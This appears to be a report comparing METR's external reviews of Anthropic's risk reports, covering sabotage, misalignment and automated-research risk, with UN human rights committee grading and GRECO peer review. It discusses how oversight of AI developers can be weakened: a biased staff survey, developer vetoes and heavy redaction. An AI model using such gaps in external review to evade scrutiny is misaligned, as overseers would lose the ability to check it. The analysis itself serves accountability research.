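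Some evidence suggests that Anthropic changed a practice after the 2025 review. METR had originally proposed that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on its models' reasoning, and it found promise in the steps Anthropic suggested for future models. Anthropic later described in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 how it had addressed such pressure in three models. This description counts as reported implementation in the terms used for recommendations.

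A report can also get worse between editions. Anthropic's 2025 conclusion depended explicitly on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. The 2026 report omitted this condition. In February METR asked for it to be restored, but it was still missing on 3 March.

METR sometimes credited edits that the public could not yet see. When it published the two Opus 4.6 reviews, METR (2026) wrote that it expected the public report to be updated to resemble the version of 3 March. In its next review, it went further and removed two issues because it expected Anthropic to fix them. METR was therefore treating changes that Anthropic had only accepted as if they had been made. But it was open about this. It also published the original review, recommended that readers use that version, and promised another update if Anthropic's changes affected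 its opinions.

### The survey of 16 employees

One recommendation from METR can be followed through several reviews. It concerns how Anthropic shows that a model lacks a dangerous capability, rather than that the model hasn't shown it yet. In October 2025, Anthropic could still point to clear errors that Opus 4 made on long tasks. METR warned that this would not last and recommended developing ways to establish an upper limit on what models can do once they can complete tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours.

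By February 2026, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for its models, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could.

Three of the 16 had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. These five changed their answers only after Anthropic contacted them, and METR thought the contact might have pressured them. METR graded the problem as minor but recommended a more rigorous process than a survey of 16 employees. The criticism and the recommendation both appear unchanged in the review of the March revision.

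METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) then examined a different Anthropic document, which claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and used the survey as its main evidence. This time Anthropic had shared the survey's questions and some details of the follow-up, and METR found more serious faults.

The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50% chance". Someone who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 49%, so even 16 identical answers couldn't establish that the risk was very low. Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and one table had questions about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead staff to understate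 what the model could do. It also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because software developers in its earlier experiments had seemed to misjudge it.

METR also learned that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted this person as a "no" because the original answer "was clearly answering something different". METR had repeated in its March reviews that all five had changed their answers. It found the mistake only after receiving more detail than the published summary contained, which is a good reason to give reviewers the underlying records.

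METR found the evidence in the report inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen nothing else. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of such automation. Anthropic was therefore probably right about Opus 4.6. But evidence from public use only becomes available after a release, and a company needs to rule out dangerous capabilities beforehand.

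METR now asked Anthropic for specific changes to the survey. It wanted Anthropic to offer an answer such as "<1% chance" or let staff enter any percentage, survey more people, use neutral wording, and describe how long participants had used the model. It also recommended other indicators of progress, such as algorithmic efficiency over time. METR removed two much smaller issues because it expected Anthropic to state that one person had not answered the question and to insert "modest" before "scaffolding improvements". Those edits would make the description of the survey accurate without fixing the survey's weaknesses.

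By August, Anthropic was also estimating how much AI had sped up its research. The *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to Anthropic's safety policy, so the report's conclusions are not directly comparable with February's. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes the public version as describing research as significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

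METR also investigated the speed-up itself in an 11-week assessment, which Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The assessment used performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with results ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, and thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

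This evidence is much closer to what METR had asked for in April than a survey with a "<50%" box. The recommendation looks partly implemented, since Anthropic was using numerical indicators and let outsiders examine far more than a questionnaire. But an 11-week outside assessment is not a routine test that the company can run before each release, and better evidence elsewhere doesn't correct the survey's wording or answer options. It is also hard to know how much METR's advice contributed, because the models were improving fast enough that Anthropic would soon have needed better evidence anyway.

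### Who could change the reviews

Readers can rely on these comparisons only if METR was free to publish its side. Each developer had some right to read METR's text before publication and to change or block it, and the terms varied:

| Review | Developer's rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Review and approval | METR removed one reference |
| Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotage report, October 2025 | Publication review, informally understood to cover only leaks | Anthropic made no changes |
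| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | METR rephrased one minor issue |
| Automated research section, April 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 summary, September 2026 | Review and editing before METR's sign-off | Anthropic published the agreed text in its system card |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Redaction and a veto | No redactions; METR made minor changes |
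| Automated research assessment and section review, November 2026 | Redaction of nonpublic information, with METR free to disclose it | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in the assessment |

Anthropic never used its veto on a review in this table. But a reviewer who knows that the company could block a report may soften it in advance, and nobody outside would be able to tell. Anthropic reduced the risk of a report being blocked without the public noticing by letting METR say publicly that the reviews of Opus 4.6 were under way. METR said in March that it wanted to replace the veto with a right to redact.

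The change took some time. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the result. A jointly edited summary is less useful for comparing the two sides because readers can't see where they originally differed. The veto still applied in October to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced a new arrangement for independent evaluators.

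METR published its November work under better terms, which allowed Anthropic to redact nonpublic information and METR to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. Anthropic then redacted far more than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

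The reason is plausible, since an account of how Anthropic had sped up its research would be useful to its competitors. The amount Anthropic redacted is a poor basis for ranking the reviews, because it depends partly on how much confidential information the reviewers had seen. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had little confidential information to reveal, while METR's November team had seen extensive private data. A developer could keep redactions low by showing reviewers very little.

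The redactions still limit what readers can check. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. A sceptical reader could therefore examine most of the relevant evidence. But in November, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about parts of it. Another expert might interpret that evidence differently but cannot see it.

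## Grades given by United Nations human rights committees

Some of the United Nations' human rights committees grade how far states have carried out their recommendations, and publish the grades. By contrast, METR and OpenAI each kept a count of what OpenAI had done about the gpt-oss recommendations, and nobody had the job of deciding between the two counts.

The UN calls these committees treaty bodies. Each is a group of independent experts who monitor how states keep to a particular human rights treaty. The Human Rights Committee, which was the first to give grades, monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty on matters such as torture, fair trials and free speech. The covenant has 175 member states, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026). The committee reviews them on an eight-year cycle. A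 state sends a report and a delegation to answer questions, and the committee then publishes its criticisms and recommendations as "concluding observations". It cannot punish a state that ignores its recommendations.

### From recommendation to grade

A review makes about 25 recommendations on average, and the committee selects two to four of them for early follow-up (Ploton 2017, *The development of grading systems*). Marcia Kran, a former follow-up rapporteur, writes in OpenGlobalRights' *Following up* that the state should be able to carry out a selected recommendation within one or two years, and that the matter should need immediate attention. In 2024, the committee selected three recommendations for the UK, on accountability for past human rights violations, counter-terrorism, and the treatment of migrants and refugees. The UK's deadline for replying is 29 March 2027 (Human Rights Tracker,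 *ICCPR concluding observations 2024, paragraph 59*).

States used to have a year to report. In 2021 the committee extended the period from two years to three, partly to match its calendar of reviews (UN Geneva, 2021). The longer period fits badly with the criteria, since a state may now report on an urgent task a year or more after it could have finished the work.

Civil society groups can send their own reports on what the state has done and may suggest grades. ISHR's *Follow-up and Grading System*, a guide from the advocacy group where Ploton worked, gives a limit of 3,500 words for these reports. Groups are meant to write after the state replies, so they can comment on its claims. Because states are often late, some groups write first, and the committee sets their reports aside until the state replies.

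One committee member, the special rapporteur for follow-up, compares the accounts and proposes grades. The full committee discusses and adopts the grades in a public meeting, then writes to the state. The UN Secretariat's *Procedures of the human rights treaty bodies* (2018) sets out a common procedure in which a committee evaluates each state's reply only once and leaves anything outstanding to the next full review. The heads of the treaty bodies endorsed this procedure, with a maximum of four priority recommendations per committee, according to the Secretariat's *Aide-mémoire on tracking the implementation status of decisions and recommendations* (2022).

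The grades therefore rest mainly on documents. The committee grades a state's claim that it has reduced prison overcrowding without inspecting the prisons, and METR similarly judged most of OpenAI's changes from the published paper. Unlike METR, the committee has a regular way for people with local knowledge to dispute the state's account before it assigns a grade.

### What the letters mean

Rodley (2009), in *Strengthening of the follow-up procedure*, considered how to assess the quality of states' replies. The UN Human Rights Committee first gave grades in 2012 and codified its procedure in 2013. The original scale divided three of the letter grades into subgrades. The table shows them beside the current definitions, from the committee's *Report on follow-up to the concluding observations of the Human Rights Committee* (2024).

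| Grade | Present meaning | Earlier subgrades |
|---|---|---|
| A | The state has given evidence of significant action towards carrying out the recommendation | None |
| B | The state has taken steps, but more information or action is necessary | B1: substantive action; B2: initial action; both needed more information |
| C | The state has replied, but its action or information is irrelevant or does not implement the recommendation | C1: the action does not implement it; C2: the reply is irrelevant |
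| D | The state has sent no follow-up report, even after reminders | D1: no reply on some recommendations or parts of them; D2: no reply after reminders |
| E | The state's information or measures contradict the recommendation or reflect a rejection of it | None; E then covered only measures that went against the recommendation |

Even an A doesn't necessarily mean that the state has fully carried out the recommendation, since a state can take "significant action" towards a goal without reaching it. Ploton describes the grade as reflecting full implementation, but the current wording doesn't support that.

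The UN Human Rights Committee's *Follow-up progress report on individual communications* (2025) dates the revised criteria to the committee's session in late 2016 but gives no reason for the change. Earlier grades suggest some possible reasons. CCPR Centre's *Follow-up to Concluding Observations* (2015), a summary by a Geneva organisation that helped create the procedure, describes the grades from July 2015. Two of them seem to be the wrong way round. Hong Kong refused outright to change a rule requiring domestic workers to live with their employers, and received a C2, the grade for an irrelevant reply. Portugal received a C1, the grade for inadequate action, because it had supplied no new information on prison overcrowding.

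At the same meeting, committee members discussed adding a C3 for states that openly refuse a recommendation without making matters worse. Such states can already be given an E, because its present definition includes rejection. Under the simpler scale, readers can no longer tell from a B whether a state has done most of the work or only started.

Grading the parts of a recommendation separately can make a coarse scale more informative. In 2018, Greece received a B for opening reception centres for unaccompanied migrant children and working on a guardianship law (UN Geneva, 2018). It received a C for the rest of the recommendation because it still detained some children for months and used intrusive and inaccurate methods to assess their age.

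A harder problem is that one grade covers both the state's reply and its action. Ploton objected in 2017 that it was often unclear whether a grade meant that the state should do more or report more, and the present B still covers both. In July 2025 the committee assessed Germany, which had replied on time and made several legal reforms, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Adopts Reports on Follow-Up to Concluding Observations* (2025). But the committee regretted the lack of data on inspections of care homes and on penalties for the misuse of restraints. A B would fit whether the homes had too few inspections, which would leave residents in danger, or Germany had merely left good figures out of its reply.

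Under the procedure it adopted in 2015, the Committee against Torture grades the quality of a state's information from 0 to 3 and, separately, the state's action from A to E. It also invites states to submit plans for the recommendations it did not select as priorities, and grades those plans from A to C, although a plan is only a promise to act. Ploton thought three sets of grades might be too complicated.

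The Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women uses four labels: implemented, partially implemented, not implemented, and insufficient information to make an assessment. The fourth serves much the same purpose as the torture committee's extra numbers, because it keeps a checker from recording a recommendation as not implemented just because evidence is missing. The Belfer Center's study of AI evaluations could have used such a category for findings that companies may have fixed without announcing it.

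The same letter can also mean different things in different committees. Under the common procedure of 2018, states get an E if they acted against the recommendation or did not respond. The Human Rights Committee gives a D to states that did not respond. Anyone comparing grades across committees has to check whether an E means that a state acted against the recommendation or failed to respond.

### Indonesia's E and Armenia's Bs

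Indonesia's case is useful because both sides agreed on the facts. In 2013 the Human Rights Committee recommended that Indonesia limit the death penalty to the most serious crimes and consider ending death sentences for drug offences. Indonesia replied that drugs threatened the country's survival, so drug offences were among the most serious crimes. Civil society groups reported that Indonesia had continued to execute people, including foreigners, for drug offences. They proposed a grade of E, which the committee gave in 2015.

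The committee had to decide only whether Indonesia could redefine "most serious crimes" to include the offences the recommendation was about. If Indonesia had been allowed to label its own response, it might have written "already done", since by its own definition it was executing people only for the most serious crimes. In OpenAI's dispute with METR over criteria for "High" capability, both sides likewise knew what OpenAI had published but disagreed about whether it was enough. The UN procedure lets the body that made the recommendation decide such disputes. This prevents the recipient from excusing itself, but it also means that the committee judges compliance with its own advice, so a state that thinks the advice was wrong will not see the committee as neutral.

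The UN Human Rights Committee could at that time question a state through several rounds, as it did with Armenia, and the later rule of one evaluation was designed to end this. In July 2012 the committee selected three recommendations to Armenia. Its *Status of follow-up to the concluding observations*, a public table of deadlines, replies and grades, shows that Armenia's first reply arrived two weeks late, in August 2013. The Helsinki Citizens' Assembly in Vanadzor sent its own report in January 2014. ISHR describes a national group's report from that month, which proposed a C for all three, and the committee gave three Cs that spring. Armenia replied again in 2015, after a reminder, and a third time in 2016.

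The matching grades in these two cases may not be independent confirmation, because the committee reads the groups' reports before deciding and has few other sources. A rival report can show that the state left something out, but the committee still has to judge whether that report is right.

In July 2025 the committee assessed Armenia again, on new recommendations. CCPR Centre (2025) reported a B for Armenia's work against domestic violence and another for its policing of protests. Armenia had passed new laws on policing and trained officers, but the committee reported continuing use of disproportionate force and still urged Armenia to hold officers accountable for violence at protests in March 2008. Some members were troubled that investigations had been pending for more than ten years. The B fits the definition because new laws and training are steps, but a reader who saw only "partially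 satisfactory" would probably expect more progress.

### How often states get good grades

The committee's status table lists grades state by state, so anyone who wants an overall rate has to count them. CCPR Centre's July 2015 summary is short enough to count in full. It covers Bolivia, Djibouti, Hong Kong, Norway, Portugal and the United States, and gives grades for 24 items.

| Grade in July 2015 | Items | Share |
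|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8% |
| B1 or B2 | 6 | 25% |
| C1 or C2 | 12 | 50% |
| A range covering two letters | 4 | 17% |

Both As went to Portugal, for reducing the number of people in pre-trial detention and for its measures against domestic violence. Half of the items received Cs, but this is a poor estimate of how states do in general, because the grades come from one meeting and three of the six states were in their second or third round, when the committee had presumably stopped asking about the points it considered settled. The committee was willing to give low grades to rich democracies. The United States, for example, received at least a partial C on four of its five items.

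There is even less evidence on how many states reply. Ploton wrote in March 2017 that the committee had assessed more than 60 countries, and Kran reports that 158 states were reviewed between 2011 and 2019. Kran's figure is probably the number of assessments rather than separate states, because the committee assessed some states up to three times. Neither Ploton nor Kran gives the number of states that owed a reply, so a reply rate can't be calculated from their figures.

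States that do not report can also distort the distribution of grades. Ploton found that the committee graded only the states that had sent in a report, although its scale included a D for those that had not. A government expecting a C could therefore avoid a grade by not reporting, and the groups that had written about it would have wasted their effort. Ploton recommended giving a D to every state that did not report.

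The same problem affects the grades on individual complaints. In states that have accepted this procedure, people can complain to the committee that the state violated their rights. If the committee agrees, it asks for a remedy and later grades what the state did. CCPR Centre's *Yearbook 2024* reports that As continued to rise gradually in 2024, Bs fell sharply, Es declined, and the committee gave no Ds. But since 2017 the committee's reports on these complaints have included only cases where the state has replied and the complainant has commented. A state that never replies is unlikely to appear in them, so the absence of Ds is weak evidence that states are cooperating.

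In its report adopted in late 2024, the committee gave Colombia mostly poor grades for its response to the disappearance of two men and the murder of a trade unionist: 12 Cs and one B. Colombia had told the committee that it had carried out 35 "investigative activities" in the disappearance case. The families' lawyers replied that after more than 21 years the investigation was still at a preliminary stage and had identified no perpetrators. The committee gave the investigation a C. When an AI developer answers a recommendation by listing meetings held and tests run, it is likewise unclear what that activity achieved.

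It is also hard to generalise from the grades because the committee grades only the recommendations it selects as priorities, two to four out of about 25. Choosing ones that a state can carry out quickly should raise the grades, while choosing urgent ones may lower them, because governments often have strong reasons for keeping the practices that alarm the committee most. A state also knows in advance which recommendations the committee will grade and can concentrate on those.

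### Whether the grades change anything

Kran defends the procedure as "proving effective", partly because committee members take it beyond Geneva. CCPR Centre had organised 31 follow-up visits to countries since 2013, 18 of them in the two years before Kran wrote. The visitors met senior officials, campaigners and journalists to discuss what the government should do next, though the visits were not official UN missions. Kran visited Laos in December 2018, five months after its review, and proposed ways to build the recommendations into development programmes the government and donors were already planning.

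Kran describes how follow-up could help but gives no figures on how often it led states to change a law or practice. The Laos visit did not produce a prompt reply. Kran says states had one year to reply, but CCPR Centre's *State Follow-up Reports* dates the country's follow-up report to September 2023, more than five years after the review. Laos may still have acted on some of the advice long before it reported.

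Ploton, who had also worked on the procedure, is similarly positive and says the grades contributed significantly to decisive government action in Mauritania. Some other states have received As, such as Mongolia for judicial reform and Angola for registering births. An A means that the state acted, but not necessarily because of the committee. The government may have planned the reform anyway, and the committee may have chosen the recommendation partly because it looked achievable.

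Krommendijk (2015), in *The Domestic Effectiveness of International Human Rights Monitoring in Established Democracies*, looked for that causal link in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland. The study found that the treaty bodies' recommendations mostly had little effect on law and policy in the three countries. When they did have an effect, it was usually because people inside the country, such as campaigners or members of parliament, had used them to press the government. Free media and independent courts might make recommendations more effective in these countries, but their governments may also be especially confident that their laws already comply.

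The study concerns recommendations in general, so it doesn't test whether grading them helps. But it makes Kran's visits look more promising than the letters, because a visit can reach the people who might press the government. It also suggests that low publicity is a serious weakness, since campaigners can't use a grade they don't know about.

The grades have long been poorly publicised. Ploton found that they appeared only in the details of follow-up reports, which the UN posted two to six months after a session without announcing them. *Improving domestic compliance with UN treaty body decisions*, an OpenGlobalRights article on individual complaints, adds that readers need to know both the UN system and its website well to follow the grading. MENA Rights Group and other organisations have asked the committee to explain more clearly what each grade means and how it assigns them. However,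 the UN did issue a press release about Indonesia's E, which received wide coverage, and an American website reported the United States' results in 2015 as a failing grade.

A low grade has no automatic consequence. UN Geneva's official summary, *Human Rights Committee Adopts Reports on Follow-Up to Concluding Observations* (2026), describes at length the committee's concerns from its March 2026 assessments of Botswana, Cambodia and Ukraine, but gives no grades. The committee welcomed Ukraine's measures to make judges and prosecutors more independent, though it wanted to know whether they had worked. It regretted that Cambodia had taken no concrete measures to combat corruption effectively, and was concerned about reports that Cambodia had imprisoned people for exposing corruption. All three states were to get a letter ending the follow-up procedure and asking them to address the remaining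 points in their next periodic reports.

ISHR suggests that campaigners use low grades against states seeking seats on the UN Human Rights Council or Security Council, or raise them in the Universal Periodic Review, where governments review one another. A government that wants a seat might care about a low grade, but it faces consequences only if someone else decides to use the grade.

### Fewer assessments since 2025

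Follow-up was short of staff well before the UN's present financial crisis. In 2017 Ploton put the staff support for the Human Rights Committee's procedure at less than one full-time employee. A year later the UN Secretariat reported that the calculation of the treaty bodies' staffing needs had left out follow-up. The General Assembly had also approved five temporary positions for the treaty bodies instead of the 11 posts the Secretary-General had requested. The Secretariat asked the committees for a procedure that would take less staff time and told them that rapporteurs would have to draft the assessment letters themselves. The Committee on the Rights of the Child had already stopped its written follow-up. Limiting each state to one evaluation made sense under these conditions, but it removed the second and third rounds that had kept pressure on states like Armenia.

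The UN then ran short of cash. ISHR reported in 2025 that six treaty bodies each had to cancel one of their three annual sessions, postponing at least 35 state reviews. The chair of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights said that over 30% of meeting time was lost that year, according to UN Geneva (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Financial Crisis Threatens to Halt Human Rights Work* (2026) adds that the UN human rights office had cut its monitoring work by more than half.

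The Human Rights Committee could not hold its autumn 2025 session and held two shorter sessions in its reporting year instead of three. It completed follow-up assessments of five states in that time: Armenia, Germany, Botswana, Cambodia and Ukraine. To assess all 175 member states once every eight-year cycle, it would need to complete about 22 assessments a year. Yvonne Donders, the rapporteur for follow-up, said in March 2026 that many reports were waiting and that a lack of money was increasingly delaying the assessments.

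The UN Human Rights Committee issued its *Concluding observations on the seventh periodic report of Germany* on 1 November 2021. Germany, which cooperated better than most states, replied on time in November 2024. The committee assessed the reply in July 2025 and deferred its remaining questions to a report due in 2028, more than six years after it made the recommendations. Ivan Šimonović, who presented the committee's annual report in March 2026, warned that it had run out of ways to work around the shortage and would be unable to carry out its mandate fully unless funding improved.

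## Peer review among governments

The UN committees' grades come from independent experts, whereas in peer review governments examine one another. Reviewers may be lenient because they know they will be reviewed too, and a harsh judgement could invite one in return. Their advice may also be more practical, because officials who supervise banks or run a police force know what their counterparts abroad can realistically do.

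Governments can organise peer review in different ways, as four systems show. The Universal Periodic Review covers the human rights record of every UN member. The Group of States against Corruption (GRECO), a body of the Council of Europe, reviews its members' safeguards against corruption. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends experts to nuclear power plants. Its recommendations go to the plant's operator rather than to a government, so of the four systems, this one is closest to a review of an AI developer.

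| System | Who judges | Evidence | When reviewers return | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Periodic Review | Other governments make recommendations, but nobody grades the results | Mainly the state's own report, plus submissions from UN bodies and civil society | About every five years | Nothing automatic; another government may repeat the recommendation |
| GRECO | Two member states draft the grades and all members adopt them | The state's report and supporting documents | After 18 months, then again after about two years | More reports, letters to ministers, a high-level visit, a public declaration |
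| FATF | Experts from other governments | Laws, and evidence of results that the country presents during a visit | Regular or more frequent follow-up | Public listing as a risk to the financial system |
| IAEA plant reviews | International experts | The plant itself | Once, after about 18 months | No penalty from the IAEA; the national regulator remains responsible |

### Supported and noted recommendations

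In the Universal Periodic Review, a state presents its record and other governments recommend improvements. The state under review can support a recommendation, support part of it or "note" it, according to *Empowering CSOs at the UPR*, a report on the role of civil society organisations. Noting a recommendation is a diplomatic way of declining it. The state is supposed to carry out the recommendations it supported, and the next review is based on its progress. It may send a voluntary report halfway through, but few states do. Global Protection Cluster (2022), a network of humanitarian organisations, reports that the UN has no official follow-up mechanism between reviews.

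The governments that made the recommendations don't reliably return to them either. When the first group of states came up for a second review, other governments followed up only 16% of the recommendations from 2008 with similar or additional ones. UPR Info, a Geneva organisation that tracks the review, doubted that states had fully carried out the other 84%, which would have explained the lack of follow-up. By the midpoint between reviews, states had usually carried out only about 10% in full.

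The number of recommendations makes follow-up harder. In *Framing the Picture*, the political scientist Edward McMahon counts almost 80,000 over the first 33 sessions. Recent sessions produced slightly over 3,000 for 14 countries, or about 215 per country, while the Human Rights Committee makes about 25 per review. A government with 215 recommendations can accept most of them and still decline every demanding one. Bangladesh, for example, received 251 in May 2018, accepted 178 (71%) and noted 73, according to FIDH's *Mid-term assessment of the status of implementation of UPR* (2020). We can learn little from the 71% without knowing what the other governments had asked for.

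### McMahon's scale

UPR Info's database uses a scale that McMahon devised for this problem. According to UPR Info's *Action category*, the scale ranks each recommendation from 1 (minimal action) to 5 (specific action), based on its first verb and the overall action requested. A recommendation that a state share information or request technical assistance gets a 1. Ranks 2 to 4 cover continuing with something, considering a change, and taking general action. On the death penalty, for example, a reviewer could ask a state to continue its national debate (2), consider abolition (3), take steps towards abolition (4) or abolish it (5).

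*Evolution Not Revolution* (McMahon, 2016) breaks down states' responses by rank. Governments generally accept soft recommendations more readily than specific ones, which is unsurprising because a promise to "continue" existing efforts commits them to very little. The acceptance rate therefore depends on what reviewers recommend as well as on the state. Suppose a government accepts 90% of general recommendations and 50% of specific ones. It will accept 70% overall if it receives equal numbers of each, but 82% if four in five are general, even though it is no more willing to change.

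McMahon's earlier study of the review's first years, *The Universal Periodic Review*, found that in every region, more democratic states tended to make more action-oriented recommendations. A state reviewed mostly by less democratic governments could therefore have a high acceptance rate because those governments asked for little.

A recommendation's subject also affects whether states accept it, which makes the effect of soft wording harder to isolate. McMahon (2013), in *The Universal Periodic Review*, compared governments' recommendations with those suggested by civil society groups. States accepted recommendations on disability much more often than those on freedom of expression. A government may find it easier to promise ramps and school places than to tolerate hostile newspapers, however a reviewer words the request.

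The same study found that most of the governments' recommendations were more general than the civil society versions, which gave the reviewed state more freedom to decide what counted as compliance. General wording can therefore raise both the acceptance rate and the reported implementation rate. For example, a state that accepted "strengthen press freedom" can later cite a training course for judges as compliance, whereas it is easy to check whether a state that accepted "repeal the criminal libel law" has done so. The Future of Life Institute's vaguer recommendations to AI developers have the same weakness.

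The scale is limited because it measures how a recommendation is worded, not how hard it is to carry out. "Publish last year's prison statistics" and "abolish the death penalty" both call for specific action, but publishing the statistics is much easier.

### UPR Info's counts at the midpoint

Since the UN doesn't count which recommendations states carry out, UPR Info tried to do so itself. Its *"Beyond promises", a study and a side event to assess the impact* describes a follow-up programme, started in 2011, that contacted reviewed states, UN agencies, national human rights institutions (official bodies such as human rights commissions) and civil society groups between reviews. UPR Info averages their answers into an index for each recommendation. If the government reports full implementation and a campaign group reports none, the recommendation counts as partly implemented, even though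 the two disagree about the facts.

The result also depends on who replies. For its *Mid-term Implementation Assessment* (2012) of Belize, UPR Info contacted five nongovernmental organisations, the country's UN mission and its human rights institution. Four of the organisations replied, but the government and the human rights institution did not. The index showed two recommendations as partly implemented, seven as not implemented and none as fully implemented. A count based only on these organisations' replies may be too harsh, but the government could have corrected it by replying.

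UPR Info's *On the road to implementation* (2012) reported that states had fully or partly implemented about 40% of recommendations by the midpoint. UPR Info's *Beyond promises* (2014) put the share at 48% two and a half years after the review. That figure comes from more than 11,000 recommendations, according to UPR Info's *Yes, the UPR is delivering results on the ground* (2014). UPR Info reported that states had fully implemented only 18% of the recommendations and partly implemented 30%.

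UPR Info describes the 48% as recommendations that "triggered action", but its method can't show that the review caused the action. A state that accepts a recommendation to continue a policy can implement it without changing anything. UPR Info also found that states carried out some recommendations they had only noted. Those states may have changed their minds, or may have already been planning the reform and disliked promising it to another government.

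Bangladesh did worse than this average in a count by its critics. In late 2020, a coalition of human rights groups assessed the 83 accepted recommendations relevant to its work. FIDH reports that the coalition considered 30 of them (36%) partly implemented and none fully implemented. The 36% may not represent all 178 recommendations that Bangladesh accepted, because the coalition assessed only those in its own fields. But Bangladesh accepted 71% of the recommendations it received, and the coalition considered none of the 83 fully implemented, which is a good reason not to use acceptance as a measure of progress.

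### How GRECO grades its members

GRECO's members have less freedom to decline recommendations, because the Council of Europe's rules require them to implement each one fully and within GRECO's time limit. An evaluation team from other member states sends a questionnaire, visits for up to five days and drafts a report with recommendations. The evaluated state can comment on the draft, but representatives of all the members debate and adopt the final version.

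The state then has 18 months to report what it has done. GRECO chooses two other members to assess the report, partly because they have a similar legal system or are nearby. They draft a grade for each recommendation, the state comments again, and the full membership adopts the grades. A recommendation can be "implemented satisfactorily or otherwise dealt with in a satisfactory manner", partly implemented or not implemented. The top grade lets a state solve the problem in a different way, which is sensible but gives the graders some discretion.

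GRECO decides the grades, but most of its evidence comes from the state being graded. Its compliance assessments are based on the state's report and supporting documents, according to GRECO's *Anti-corruption trends, challenges and good practices in Europe & the United States* (2025). Evaluators visit the state before GRECO makes its recommendations, and they usually don't return to check whether, for example, ministers use a new ethics adviser.

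In the fifth evaluation round, which began in 2017 and covers central governments and law enforcement, GRECO closes a case early if the state has satisfied every recommendation. Otherwise the state reports again after 18 months, and GRECO normally closes the case if the state has satisfied at least two-thirds. Partly implemented recommendations don't count towards this threshold. According to *GRECO UK 5th round addendum to the second compliance report*, the UK had implemented eight of 12 recommendations, exactly two-thirds, and partly implemented three more. GRECO ended the procedure in March 2025, more than seven years after the evaluation, with four recommendations still not fully implemented.

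Croatia had fully implemented 11 of its 17 recommendations and partly implemented the other six, according to the Council of Europe's *Croatia*. Unlike the UK, it had at least started on all of them, but its full implementation rate of 65% was just below the two-thirds threshold. GRECO can make an exception for a state marginally below the threshold, taking into account the importance of each recommendation. GRECO told Croatia to step up its efforts.

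States that miss the threshold enter a special procedure. They must report again within 12 months, and GRECO can have letters sent to progressively more senior people, up to the foreign minister. It can also ask the state to receive a high-level delegation. If these measures fail, it may close the case and publish a declaration of non-compliance. At the end of 2024, 15 states were in the fifth-round procedure, including some not known for corruption, such as Denmark, Finland and Sweden.

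Belarus was the first state that GRECO publicly declared non-compliant. Emerging Europe's *GRECO declares Belarus non-compliant with anti-corruption standards* reports that 20 of the 24 recommendations GRECO had made in 2012 were still outstanding. Belarus had never allowed GRECO to publish any of its evaluation or compliance reports, so people in Belarus could not use them to press the government. Belarus left GRECO in 2024.

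GRECO needs a member's permission to publish its report on that member, which resembles the veto Anthropic held over METR's early reviews. Most members agree to publication soon after GRECO adopts a report. In 2024, GRECO's plenary proposed amending the article on publication, but the committee of governments that oversees its budget decided not to amend it for the time being.

### GRECO's implementation rates

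The Council of Europe announced the latest implementation rates in June 2026. By the end of 2025, states had fully or partly implemented almost 90% of the recommendations from the fourth round, which concerned members of parliament, judges and prosecutors. In the fifth round, the rate was 69.6% for central governments and 77.2% for law enforcement. The announcement doesn't separate full from partial implementation, so the table adds the breakdown that GRECO published for the end of 2024. For the three groups in the fourth round, the 2025 figures are the total minus the recommendations that states had not implemented.

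| Recommendations about | Fully, end of 2024 | Partly, end of 2024 | Not, end of 2024 | Fully or partly, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of parliament | 47.2% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 84.5% |
| Judges | 62.2% | 27.0% | 10.9% | 91.4% |
| Prosecutors | 69.6% | 22.0% | 8.4% | 94.3% |
| All of the fourth round | 59.1% | 28.8% | 12.2% | Almost 90% |
| Central governments | 23.3% | 39.7% | 37.0% | 69.6% |
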